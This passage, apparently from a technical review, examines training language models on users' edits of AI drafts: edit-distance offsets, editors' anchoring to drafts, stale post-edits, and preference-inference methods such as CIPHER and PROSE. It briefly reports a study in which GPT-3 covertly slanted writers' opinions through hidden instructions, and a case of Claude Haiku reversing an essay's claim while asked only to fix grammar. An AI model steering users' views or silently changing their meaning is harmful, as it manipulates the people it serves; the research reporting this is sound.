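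Amini and colleagues tested the offset by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to score them. They ran DPO and the offset version with many different settings, then looked for the models that no other model beat on both sentiment and closeness to the starting model. With 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, all of these models came from the offset version, and with 7,500 pairs 66% did. On a task of avoiding toxic text, the offset version's share fell from 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs to 57% with 10,000. For summaries, where the offset came from people's quality ratings, the offset version also won more often than DPO on average.

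In the sentiment test, the score behind the offset was the same quantity that the experiment measured at the end. An edit log has no such score, but it always has an edit distance, and it is tempting to use that instead:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y') - r(y) - \alpha D(y, y')\big),$$

where D is the edit distance. Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.1. The loss reaches 0.69, where ordinary DPO starts, when the gap equals the offset. The table shows how many times likelier the edited version must have become, relative to the draft, to get that far. The lower row replaces the distance with the severity weights of 1 and 5.

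| Source of the offset | Polite rewrite | Date change |
|---|---|---|
| edit distance | 20 times | 2.7 times |
| severity weight | 2.7 times | 148 times |

Training on edit distance gives the tone edit the most weight and the deadline edit hardly any. Dividing the distance by the length of the draft would not change this, because both edits start from the same seven tokens.

If users weigh the work of editing against the benefit, an edit shows that the benefit was worth at least the work, but not how much more it was worth. Three changes made for politeness suggest that the user cared about politeness at least enough to make them. One change to a date sets a lower minimum, but the correction could be worth a hundred times that minimum. A long edit distance can therefore support a claim that a preference was not weak, but a short one is not evidence that the preference was weak.

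Some methods already use edit distance as a crude weight by leaving out certain edits, but they leave out different ones. CIPHER, from Gao and colleagues, infers a new preference only if the distance is above a threshold, so with a threshold of 1 or more it would learn nothing from the date change. Yao and colleagues instead dropped the pairs of drafts and reference summaries that differed most.

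Jeong and colleagues' filter for clinical notes removes edits by type, in effect giving personal and unsupported edits a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. In ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining edits, a corrected dose therefore counts no more than a reworded phrase of the same length.

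## How close is an edited text to what the editor would have written?

Editors read the draft before they decide what to change, so the edited text ends up closer to the draft than a text they wrote from scratch would be. Suppose a user typing the example email from scratch would have written "Hi Ben, any chance I could get the report by Friday?" Starting from the draft "Please send the report by Friday.", she makes the polite rewrite and sends it. Her edited version is 3 tokens from the draft and 8 from her own wording. She may still be happy with it, because it was good enough and more changes would have taken more time.

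This pull, called anchoring, affects each reading of an edit differently. If the edited version is used as a target, the model learns the words that came from the draft as if the editor had chosen them. Treating the edit as a preference is more reliable, because she did prefer her version to the draft, but it gives no information about the words she left alone. DPO largely ignores those words, while the token-marking method of Yao and colleagues rewards them as if she had approved of them, when she may only have tolerated them. The edit cost is 3, which is too low, because the draft was 9 tokens from what she would have written.

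Anchoring can also stop a model from improving further. The contraction lemma of Misra and colleagues requires every draft to have some chance of being edited into the best text. Once drafts are close enough for a user to accept them unchanged, the log fills with empty edits and the remaining gap stays.

Researchers cannot observe the same person writing the same text both with and without having seen the draft, so they compare different people, tasks or machines.

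### Edited and fresh translations

Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited translations with translations from scratch in three datasets. He measured lexical variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. To measure how closely the order of word classes, such as nouns and verbs, resembled that of the source language, he trained one model on word-class sequences from the source language and another on sequences from the target language, then checked how much better each translation fitted the target-language model.

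The table shows how far machine drafts and edited versions fell below translations from scratch. A lower score for word order means the text follows the source language more closely.

| Texts | Variety, machine | Variety, edited | Word order, machine | Word order, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| news, German–English | −2.9% | −2.1% | −33.7% | −13.8% |
| news, English–German | −3.6% | −1.8% | −32.3% | −11.3% |
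| news, Spanish–German | −5.9% | −1.3% | −20.7% | −8.6% |
| subtitles, English–German | −10.9% | −3.9% | −18.7% | −6.3% |
| subtitles, English–French | −6.0% | −1.2% | −11.1% | −2.0% |
| news, Chinese–English | −7.0% | −4.8% | −3.1% | −3.3% |

In the first five rows, the editors closed 30% to 80% of the gap in variety. This comparison isn't possible for the last row, because the editors worked from a different system's drafts. Edited versions also had a smaller share of content words than fresh translations in every row, and they were closer in length to the source in every row except English–French. Toral's explanation is that the draft primes the translator, who improves it but doesn't reach the variety of someone who translates from scratch.

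Some of the difference has other causes. The editors in the first five rows were told to make light corrections, so they had reason to leave awkward but acceptable wording alone. But the Chinese–English editors did a full edit, and their texts still had 4.8% less variety. Professionals edited the subtitles, while the volunteers who translated them from scratch may not all have had professional training. In the first three rows, the fresh translations were made from the Czech originals, while the machines translated from German, English or Spanish.

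Anchored text isn't necessarily worse. Toral recounts a 2015 survey by Bowker and Buitrago Ciro in which 49% of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada preferred post-edited library information and 42% preferred a translation from scratch. In an older test by Fiederer and O'Brien, readers rated edited passages of a software manual higher for accuracy and lower for style than fresh translations, but chose the fresh translations overall 63% of the time. Daems and colleagues found that neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could tell which texts were post-edited. The traces Toral measured are averages over hundreds of sentences and may not be visible in any single sentence.

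### Corrections that outlive the system they corrected

The draft's influence becomes a practical problem when a company replaces its model but keeps its archive of edits. Dhaipule and colleagues at Amazon took 24,220 English–Hindi segments that translators had corrected for an older system and had a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, translate the same sources. The average TER was 0.426 between the post-edit and the old draft, and 0.517 between the post-edit and the new model's translation. The post-edit was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of segments and closer to the new translation in 23.7%. If the editors had worked independently of the draft, the two distances should have been similar. The whole archive is probably even closer to the old system, because the sample was filtered to include only certain kinds of correction, which excluded drafts that nobody changed.

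Dhaipule and colleagues call these *stale preferences*. They say the post-edits are typically worse than the new model's translations on most aspects of quality and better on a few, such as the company's style. They don't include a table of this comparison, but fine-tuning the new model on the post-edits did lower its pass rate on four of seven quality checks.

Their objective, StalePO, has three parts. Let b be a translation that the model wrote before training. The loss is

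$$L = \sigma(\tilde r(y')) - \sigma(\tilde r(y') - \tilde r(y)) + \lambda \max\left(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x)}\right),$$

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \sum_t \text{KL}_t(y)\right).$$

The first two terms of L are APO-down, which tends to make both the old draft and the editor's version less likely, but lowers the old draft's probability more. The model learns what the editor objected to without copying the editor's version.

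The λ term penalizes any drop in the probability of the model's own translation, b. The penalty is 2.3λ if that probability falls to a tenth of its starting value, and zero if it rises. Dhaipule and colleagues call this term an anchor, but it is unrelated to the anchoring of editors.

The third part is the sum inside r̃. KL_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen and the trained model's predictions for token t, so it is zero where the predictions haven't changed. The probability of a whole text can stay the same while the model concentrates its next-token predictions on a few tokens. Summing the divergence over every position penalizes that change.

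The test used 5,000 new segments for each language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each translation passed checks for legality, markup, terminology, local formats, company style, accuracy and fluency. The table shows the percentage-point changes in the Hindi pass rates.

| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
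| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the token-level part | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with the protective term | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| downward push alone | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| downward push and protective term | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| all three parts (StalePO) | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

None of the three parts works alone. The downward push trains the model to avoid certain outputs but does nothing to preserve its own good translations, and the model moved steadily away from them during training. The protective term preserves those translations, but the DPO loss used with it may still raise the probability of an inferior post-edit. The token-level part controls how the predictions change at each position but, like the protective term, does not determine the direction of the change.

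Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary. The evidence is strongest for the protective term, because removing it from the full objective left results near those of the starting model. The downward push and the protective term gave half the gain without the token-level part. There is no result for the protective and token-level parts without the downward push.

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments. In their ratings, the share of segments passing every check rose 13.8 points, close to the model judge's 14.9, and accuracy fell 3.5 points, compared with the judge's 5.4. The model had learned to choose everyday words, many of them English words in Hindi script, over formal Sanskrit-derived ones, and it sometimes simplified too much. Most of the lost accuracy came from short untranslated passages that the translators rated as minor errors.

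The Turkish gain was 4.6 points, with accuracy up by 1.0. The Turkish starting model was stronger and its archive was unfiltered, whereas for Hindi a classifier had selected edits that modernised the style or tidied the punctuation. No translators checked the Turkish results. Amazon doesn't publish the pass rates, so outsiders can't tell how good the system was before or after the 14.9-point gain. The comparisons also come from a single training run for each method.

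Stale post-edits distort evaluation as well as training. When the Hindi models were scored by similarity to new post-edits from the old pipeline, SFT raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8 and StalePO lowered it to 36.4. A company relying on that score would have picked the SFT model, which passed the company's own checks less often. StalePO can't improve a new model that already beats the post-edits on everything, and Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitation if the post-edits are better throughout.

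### Writing in one's own voice

Someone writing a wedding speech has more freedom than a translator, who is bound to a source text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as vows and apology letters. For some tasks, participants wrote alone from their own notes. For others, they spent at least two minutes editing a draft of about 150 words that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from their notes. The researchers compared the styles of the texts using a model trained to recognise authors.

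Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards each person's unaided writing, but the edited texts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to machine text than to that writing. Each person's edited texts also resembled other participants' edited texts more than that person's unaided writing. People made individual changes, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable", but all left the same things in.

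The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Perhaps they overlooked traces of machine writing, or perhaps the style model measures features that don't matter to them. If the second explanation is right, the edited version is a fair target after all. Baumler and colleagues also warn that they may have underestimated how well the edited texts match the participants' own style, because they had only two unaided texts to compare with, written for different tasks.

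A draft can also change what the editor wants to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with a favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with a critical one were about twice as likely to argue the opposite. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone.

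The suggestions continued the writer's own text and had a deliberately strong slant, so ordinary drafts probably have a weaker effect. Yet most writers didn't notice the slant. Even among those whose opinion the suggestions contradicted, only 30% found them unbalanced. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a participant who meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media and accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". An edit log would correctly record that text as approved, but the approval isn't evidence of what the writer believed beforehand.

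### What an empty edit means

Researchers often take an unedited draft as a sign that the user was satisfied with it. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), for instance, counts translations that a post-editor left unchanged as acceptable to that editor. That may be right for a careful professional, but people can also leave a draft unchanged for other reasons.

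An editor's instructions can keep an edited text from matching what the editor would have written. *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that post-editors are usually told not to improve style, so a sentence they leave unchanged may be accurate but clumsy. Zouhar and colleagues gave the same unedited machine translation to post-editors and to reviewers who were told to fix only true errors. The post-editors' version had a similarity of 0.80 to the machine translation, and the reviewers' version 0.92. The reviewers' expectations may have mattered as much as their instructions, since reviewers normally receive text that someone has already corrected. When the text was a human translation, the reviewers changed slightly more than the post-editors (0.87 against 0.90).

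Haste is another reason. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, the opinions of people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the faster ones may also have cared less about the question. Tired editors might behave similarly, but none of these studies measured fatigue.

The editor may also have missed errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because the clinician has to remember what the note should contain, and a fluent note looks complete even if it leaves out an allergy.

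A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share f of drafts contain a fault, editors leave a faulty draft untouched with probability m, and they never touch a sound one. Then the share of empty edits that hide a fault is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{empty edit}) = \frac{f\,m}{f\,m + 1 - f}.$$

If 30% of drafts are faulty and editors leave 20% of those unchanged, 8% of the unchanged drafts are faulty. If hurried editors leave 60% of the faulty drafts unchanged, the share is 20%. An empty edit is still evidence that the draft was good, but the strength of that evidence depends on m, the fraction of faulty drafts that editors leave unchanged, and the log doesn't contain m.

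*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials clinicians used few of the replies a model drafted for them, and nearly always edited the ones they used. A log of sent messages leaves out the drafts that clinicians ignored, which probably include the worst ones.

### When another model does the editing

A user may ask a second AI tool to tidy the draft, and the edited version then contains that tool's habits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) measured those habits using 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

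The models' revisions were larger than the students' and all went in the same direction, while the students' varied. On a measure of how much the mix of words changed, the students scored about 0.2 to 0.3 and Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while students' own revisions typically changed the use of any word class by less than 5%. Some edits also changed the meaning. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

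Edits that are all biased the same way do more harm in training data than random errors. The quirks of a thousand people partly cancel out, but a model trained on a thousand edits by one tool learns that tool's quirks. Such edits also inflate the edit cost, since a user who wanted one comma fixed appears to have rewritten the paragraph. These essays were written by people, and a model may change another model's draft less. *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing* (2023) found that GPT-4 can itself be anchored by a draft. When it reasoned step by step before editing, its edited translation was closer to the draft than to the translation it wrote from scratch, and editing a poor draft could produce a worse translation than translating without one.

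Paid annotators have a financial reason to use language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used one for a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Language models are unusually well suited to that task, so the estimate may not apply to editing.

An editor's skill also affects how much they change. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Picton and colleagues in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, while those who had enjoyed writing added their own thinking. An editor who can't judge or improve a draft leaves it unchanged, as does an expert who finds nothing wrong with it, so a company that mixes edits from novices and specialists should not count the two groups' untouched drafts equally. Access to context matters too. Zouhar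 and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who corrected translations without seeing the source text produced worse results than those who could see it.

### Detecting and reducing the bias

Asking editors whether a text is really theirs doesn't work well. In Baumler and colleagues' study, people's ratings of how much a text sounded like them correlated at only 0.24 with the measured similarity. Most writers in Jakesch's study believed the assistant hadn't influenced them.

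Comparing texts is more reliable. A developer can run Dhaipule and colleagues' test on any archive, since it needs only the old drafts, the edits and the new model's answers. If the edits are much closer to the old drafts than to the new answers, that is a reason not to use them as targets or references. The test can't show whether an editor liked the old wording or merely put up with it. To find that out, some people would have to write from scratch, as in Toral's data, which costs more but shows directly how edited text differs from unaided writing.

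A second editor can estimate how many faults the first one missed. Zouhar and colleagues' reviewers changed the post-edited texts only a little (the average similarity was 0.93), but they still marked errors with a total severity of about 0.5 per sentence, where a minor error counts 1. The severity was 0.83 for the unedited machine translation among their texts, 0.28 after a post-editor corrected it, and 0.61 for a translation from scratch. The draft seems to have helped more than it hurt here, but the comparison is rough because it covered 99 lines of text and used different people for each version.

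Time logs can flag drafts that an editor accepted unchanged in less time than it would take to read them. A long editing time is weaker evidence that the final text is what the editor would have written. The longest time in Zouhar's data was 1,482 seconds for a single word, presumably because the translator had gone to do something else. Jakesch's slower writers still shifted towards the model's opinion.

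Tools can also highlight likely errors for editors. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional post-editors in two translation directions, comparing human and automatic highlights. Whether the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed, and human highlights differed only modestly from automatic ones. Highlights may also create a new form of anchoring if editors stop reading the unmarked parts, which would make a text left unchanged harder to interpret.

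To detect edits made with another model, Veselovsky and colleagues combined keystroke logs with a classifier trained to recognise synthetic text. Keystroke logs show whether a paragraph was pasted in all at once, but people also paste their own sentences. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that preventive measures such as disabling copy and paste, showing the task as an image and giving explicit instructions reduce the use of language models but don't end it. These measures suit paid annotation, but a writing assistant that blocked pasting would lose users. A developer who collects edits from ordinary work can therefore filter out suspicious records but can't do much to prevent them.

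## Can an assistant work out what a writer wants from the writer's corrections?

A developer can have a language model describe what one writer's edits have in common, then add that description to the writer's later prompts, instead of training a model on a large archive of edits. If a writer keeps turning commands into questions, the description might be "phrases requests as questions". The model's parameters don't change, and the writer can read and correct the description. Gao and colleagues proposed this approach in a framework called PRELUDE (preference learning from user's direct edits) and built an algorithm for it, CIPHER.

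### How PRELUDE and CIPHER work

PRELUDE uses the same kind of rounds as coactive learning, each with a context x_t, a draft y_t and an edited version y′_t. Before writing the draft, the assistant infers a description f_t of what the user wants and adds it to its prompt. The edit distance between y_t and y′_t is c_t, and the goal is to keep the sum of c_t over all rounds low. Every use of the assistant produces an edit to learn from, so there is no separate training phase.

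The framework assumes that a latent preference f*_t drives all the edits in a round, and that an assistant that guessed this preference correctly would need the fewest possible corrections. It might still need some, because the model can follow a correct description of the preference badly and users sometimes edit against their own preferences.

CIPHER is a way of guessing f_t. It has two settings: k, the number of past rounds to consult, and δ, the largest edit that counts as minor. Each round has seven steps:

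1. The user supplies x_t, such as the notes for an email.
2. A small model turns x_t into a vector. CIPHER finds the k earlier contexts whose vectors point in the most similar direction and fetches the preference stored with each.
3. If k is more than 1, the language model merges these preferences into one short phrase, f_t. If k is 1, the single stored preference becomes f_t. In the first round the history is empty, and so is f_t.
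4. The language model writes y_t from x_t and f_t.
5. The user edits y_t into y′_t, at a cost of c_t.
6. If c_t is at most δ, CIPHER keeps f_t as the preference for this round. If c_t is above δ, the language model compares y_t with y′_t and writes a short phrase that explains the edit.
7. CIPHER adds the vector and the preference to its history.

Step 6 treats minor edits differently because a model asked to explain the edits to an almost unchanged draft would infer that the user has no preference. CIPHER would then replace a description that had just worked with that inference.

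Suppose k = 1 and δ = 1, and a user's first notes are for asking Ben to send a report by Friday. With no history to draw on, the assistant drafts "Please send the report by Friday." The user changes this to "Could you send the report by Friday?" The edit distance is 3, which is above δ, so CIPHER uses the model to infer a preference from the edit and stores "polite requests phrased as questions".

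In the second round, the notes are for a request to Ana about slides due on Monday. CIPHER fetches its only record, and the assistant drafts "Could you check the slides by Monday?" The user changes "Monday" to "Tuesday", which is one edit instead of the four that "Please check the slides by Monday." would have needed. The edit distance doesn't exceed δ, so CIPHER stores the same preference again. With δ = 0, the model would have had to infer a style preference from the change of day.

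### The test with a simulated writer

Gao and colleagues ran CIPHER for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails, which Misra and colleagues later reused for fine-tuning. The summaries covered five kinds of document and the emails covered four, and each kind had its own hidden list of preferences. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played the user. The simulated user first judged whether a draft met the hidden preferences and edited it only if it didn't, because GPT-4 always changed something when told to edit straight away.

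The table shows the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. MPNET and BERT are models that turn contexts into vectors, and both CIPHER rows use k = 5.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| no learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| one preference, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| one preference, inferred again in every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
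| CIPHER with MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER with BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| the true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER cut edit distance by 31% for summaries, using its MPNET version, and by 73% for emails, using its BERT version. Using one version for both tasks would have cut it by about 32% for summaries and 68% for emails with MPNET, or by 26% and 73% with BERT.

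The assistant did worse on summaries when it learned a single preference for every context than when it learned nothing. A user who wants bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a children's story for news has more to fix when the assistant uses one style for both than when it writes neutrally. The result is firmer for the method that inferred a preference in every round, because the other method's total varied by about 17,000 between runs.

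The large gain on emails is harder to explain. CIPHER is meant to work by finding similar contexts. With MPNET and k = 5, about three quarters of the contexts it retrieved for summaries were of the right kind, but for emails only about 26% were, hardly better than the 25% expected from picking at random among four kinds. Some of the gain may therefore come from preferences that suit several kinds of email.

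Even the best version left users with four to five times as much editing as the true preference did. Gao and colleagues found that the most common failure on summaries was an incomplete explanation of an edit. The model often missed that the user wanted brevity or the second person. Wrong guesses could also persist. For paper abstracts, the description in round 20 correctly included emojis but also included bullet points, which were not on the hidden list, and both were still there in round 193. If the user accepts a draft written from a partly wrong description, step 6 copies the whole description into the history.

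Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people, using the MPNET version on summaries. In the first, seven people compared 15 pairs of texts, and the majority decided each pair. CIPHER's text won 73.3% of comparisons against the method that puts past edits in the prompt. Its reported win rate against the model that had the true preference is 23.7%, which doesn't match any whole number of wins out of 15 (three would be 20% and four 26.7%). In the second check, three people edited 20 texts to fit a stated preference. The total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER's texts and 98 for those written with the true preference. People left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the others. Both checks gave people a preference to apply, so neither shows whether CIPHER can discover a preference that someone already has.

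### Checking a description before keeping it

CIPHER describes the user's preferences once and never tests the description. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) revises the description repeatedly, splits it into single preferences, and checks each against several examples of the user's writing. The same group refined the method as PROSE in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025).

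Both methods learn from texts that the user writes alone. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues moved away from edits because of anchoring. In one of their examples, the user wants a summary for young children of an article on hot dogs, but the assistant wrongly believes that the user wants questions and answers. The simulated user makes the words simpler but keeps the question-and-answer format, so the edit contains no evidence against the wrong guess. When the same user summarises the article from scratch, the result is two ordinary paragraphs.

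They also object to edit distance as a score. Two haikus about hot dogs, written from the same instruction, were 17 edits apart, but one of them was only 16 edits from a plain one-sentence summary. So an assistant that follows a preference perfectly can seem to need more correction than one that ignores it.

PROSE starts with a description of the user's preferences, writes its own version of the user's text from it, and adjusts the description to reduce the difference between the two texts. It repeats this up to five times. A language model then scores how well the user's relevant earlier texts support each preference, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to 2 (strongly confirms), and PROSE drops any preference whose average score falls below a threshold.

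This helps with the polite rewrite, which could mean either that the user phrases requests as questions or that the user avoids the word "please". If the user later writes "Could you please check the slides?", the first explanation might score 2 on both texts. The second would score 2 on the first text and −2 on the later one, for an average of 0, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. But if both emails went to Ben, the check couldn't distinguish a general habit from a way of writing to Ben. Anchoring would also make the check less reliable on edited texts, because phrases left over from the draft would count as support.

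Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME, a revised version of Gao and colleagues' tasks, with GPT-4o as the user. A model scored each text from −2 to 2 on how well it showed the user's true preferences. The scores are averages over four language models and both tasks.

| What the assistant had in its prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| a description from CIPHER, with k = 1 | 0.14 |
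| a description from a single inference, with PROSE's wording of the prompts | 0.74 |
| a description from PROSE | 1.07 |
| the user's earlier texts | 1.37 |
| a description from PROSE and the earlier texts | 1.49 |
| the true preferences | 1.83 |

PROSE's advantage over CIPHER is 33% of the gap between having no information and having the true preferences. About two thirds of that advantage came from better-worded prompts, as the third row shows. Checking against earlier texts added less than two percentage points. The check mostly removed harmless extra rules, such as one to include personal details about characters, which fitted only one passage.

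Giving the model the user's earlier texts worked better than giving it any description of them, although PROSE's descriptions matched the texts when the model was GPT-4o, the strongest one tested. Descriptions were weakest on format. Instead of "write in the style of a tweet", the models tended to list separate habits, such as using emojis and one or two hashtags. When 16 people compared outputs, they preferred those based on both PROSE's descriptions and the earlier texts to those based on the earlier texts alone 69.4% of the time, and to CIPHER's 91.8% of the time.

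PLUME used deliberately unusual preferences, such as rhyming summaries in the form of a screenplay with modern slang, so that a model wouldn't satisfy them by default. Most people's preferences are less obvious, and a method that can infer a preference for rhyme may miss a dislike of long openings.

### Corrections from real writers

Jeong and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues' simulated edits were not based on real editing behaviour. Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that this difference mattered when they ran a simplified version of the experiment with both human and simulated users, in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. The task was to adapt summaries of short Wikipedia articles to a particular audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One version of the assistant did not learn from edits, one had up to five past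 edits in its prompt, and one kept a running list of inferred preferences.

With GPT-4o as the user, both learning methods beat the version without learning after a single edit, then stopped improving. With people, the version without learning and the version with past edits showed no significant improvement over ten summaries. The version with the running list did improve, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to have simply cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect that the slower software tired participants or drove away the more careful ones, and conclude that neither method gave people any benefit.

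A comparison of the edited texts suggests why. Summaries for children averaged 88 tokens after people edited them and 157 after the simulated user, GPT-4o, did. GPT-4o rewrote drafts thoroughly and in a consistent style, which made its preferences easy to infer. When people made the edits, the model correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it didn't record the length before or after editing, and later summaries didn't get shorter. Its descriptions also included little about which parts people had removed or why.

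The study kept only 30 of its 76 participants, dropping those who didn't finish, took under five minutes or left the first summary unchanged. It also left out CIPHER's retrieval of similar contexts, so it isn't a direct test of CIPHER. Participants wrote for an assigned audience, which may have weakened any personal style.

Other studies also find that many people edit too little to reveal much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers could edit a machine-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They made so few and such small changes that the researchers dropped their planned measure of edit distance and recorded only whether each writer edited the paragraph. When a writer changes nothing, CIPHER stores its current description again, whatever the writer's reason.

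The amount of editing also varies greatly between people. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared drafts of clinical notes with the versions clinicians finalised. Heavy editors, 13.5% of the total, removed an average of 133 everyday medical terms, whereas the median change in the patient history section was 8. An assistant could learn quickly from the heavy editors but would get few corrections from the others.

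People may still like editing a model's drafts. In the study of personal texts by Baumler and colleagues, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit a draft than write alone. Those who preferred to write alone cared more about the drafts' lack of originality, which a description of the writer's style would not fix.

### Taste, fact or exception

A model that explains an edit has to decide what kind of change it was. *DoubleAgents* (2025), which presents an assistant that plans and sends emails for its user, instructs the model to describe edits to an email only if they concern format or style, and to ignore changes of content. The model would learn from a change of "Best regards," to "Thanks," but not from a changed date. CIPHER similarly instructs its model to look for writing style and formatting, and uses δ as a second safeguard. But a factual correction can be long. If a user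 adds three sentences about a cancelled meeting, a model told to find a stylistic reason may conclude that the user likes detail.

A filter that keeps only style edits can also discard useful corrections of content. *Editing with AI* (2025) describes doctors in India who revised a model's answers to patients' questions. They changed prices from dollars to rupees and replaced the name of one type of eye surgery with that of a type more common there. These corrections would be right again for the next patient. The doctors complained of having to make similar edits in several parts of an answer, and a few admitted skipping small local corrections when the answer seemed "good enough". A rule such as "give prices in rupees" would save them this work.

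It is more useful to ask whether the correction will apply again. *TellOnce* (2026) does this for coding assistants that receive corrections in words. Its learner records requirements that should hold in future tasks, each with its scope, conditions, exceptions and supporting feedback. It leaves out instructions that apply only to the current task, such as "be detailed this time". An edit rarely includes words like "this time", so an assistant that learns from edits alone has to wait for the edit to be repeated or ask the writer.

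In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) used real chat logs to test whether a model could predict a user's request for changes before the user sent it. Some requests were inherently hard to predict, so Kikuta trained a second model to hold back suggestions that were unlikely to be right. With this filter at one setting, one of the five displayed suggestions was correct 12 to 25 percentage points more often. An assistant that infers a writer's preferences could likewise suggest an uncertain preference before applying it to every draft.

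Preferences also change, and CIPHER has no way to discard old ones. Suppose a user who has long written formal emails to a client starts writing informally. After the first informal edit, the five most similar past emails might have four formal preferences and one informal one. The merging step picks the most common preference, so the next draft is formal again. This can keep happening because CIPHER retrieves records by similarity, regardless of date. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can shift over time, but their simulated user's preferences never did.

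Sometimes it's better to keep an old preference than to delete it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that keeps a withdrawn preference and marks it as retracted. Suppose a user no longer wants bullet points and an assistant is choosing between several plans for a report, one of which proposes "a list of key takeaways". An assistant that had deleted the preference wouldn't know to avoid that plan, and one that had kept it without a mark might choose it. With the mark, the assistant can recognise that the list is something the user no longer wants and avoid that plan.

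### A description or a model for each user

The main alternative is to fine-tune a copy of the model on each person's edits. Gao and colleagues argue that this becomes very expensive with millions of users. Training only a small set of added parameters for each person lowers the cost, but companies test a model's safety before release, and those results may no longer hold after further training.

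A description adds tokens to every request, although not many in CIPHER's case. On summaries, the MPNET version used about 1,500 tokens a round, compared with 750 for no learning and 4,000 for a prompt that contained past edits. PROSE used about six times as many tokens as the single-inference method to infer its description, but its prompts were about a tenth as long as those containing the user's earlier texts. CIPHER learned within 200 rounds, while Misra and colleagues fine-tuned on at least 10,000 edits for each task. Someone who edited ten drafts a day would need almost three years to produce that many.

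Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared a description of a writer's preferences with a model fine-tuned on the same writer's edits. Earlier texts worked better than descriptions, which suggests that some habits are hard to put into words. Fine-tuning might capture them, and it would probably work best for a writer with a large archive and stable habits.

For privacy, the details of storage matter more than the choice between a personal description and a personal model. CIPHER stores a vector and a short phrase for each round, so it doesn't need to keep the emails, though a phrase such as "informal with family, curt with the landlord" can itself be revealing. PROSE keeps the user's own texts because it checks new preferences against them. A company could delete a personal model as easily as a personal description, but it couldn't easily remove one edit that the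 user regrets from the trained parameters. Gao and colleagues say that developers should ask permission before learning from edits and let users withdraw it at any time.

Readable preferences give users more control because users can find and correct a wrong one, which they can't do with a set of parameters. But editing the list may have side effects. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the preferences by length instead of leaving them in the model's order, performance fell by 11%. A user who tidies the list without changing its meaning could therefore make the drafts worse.

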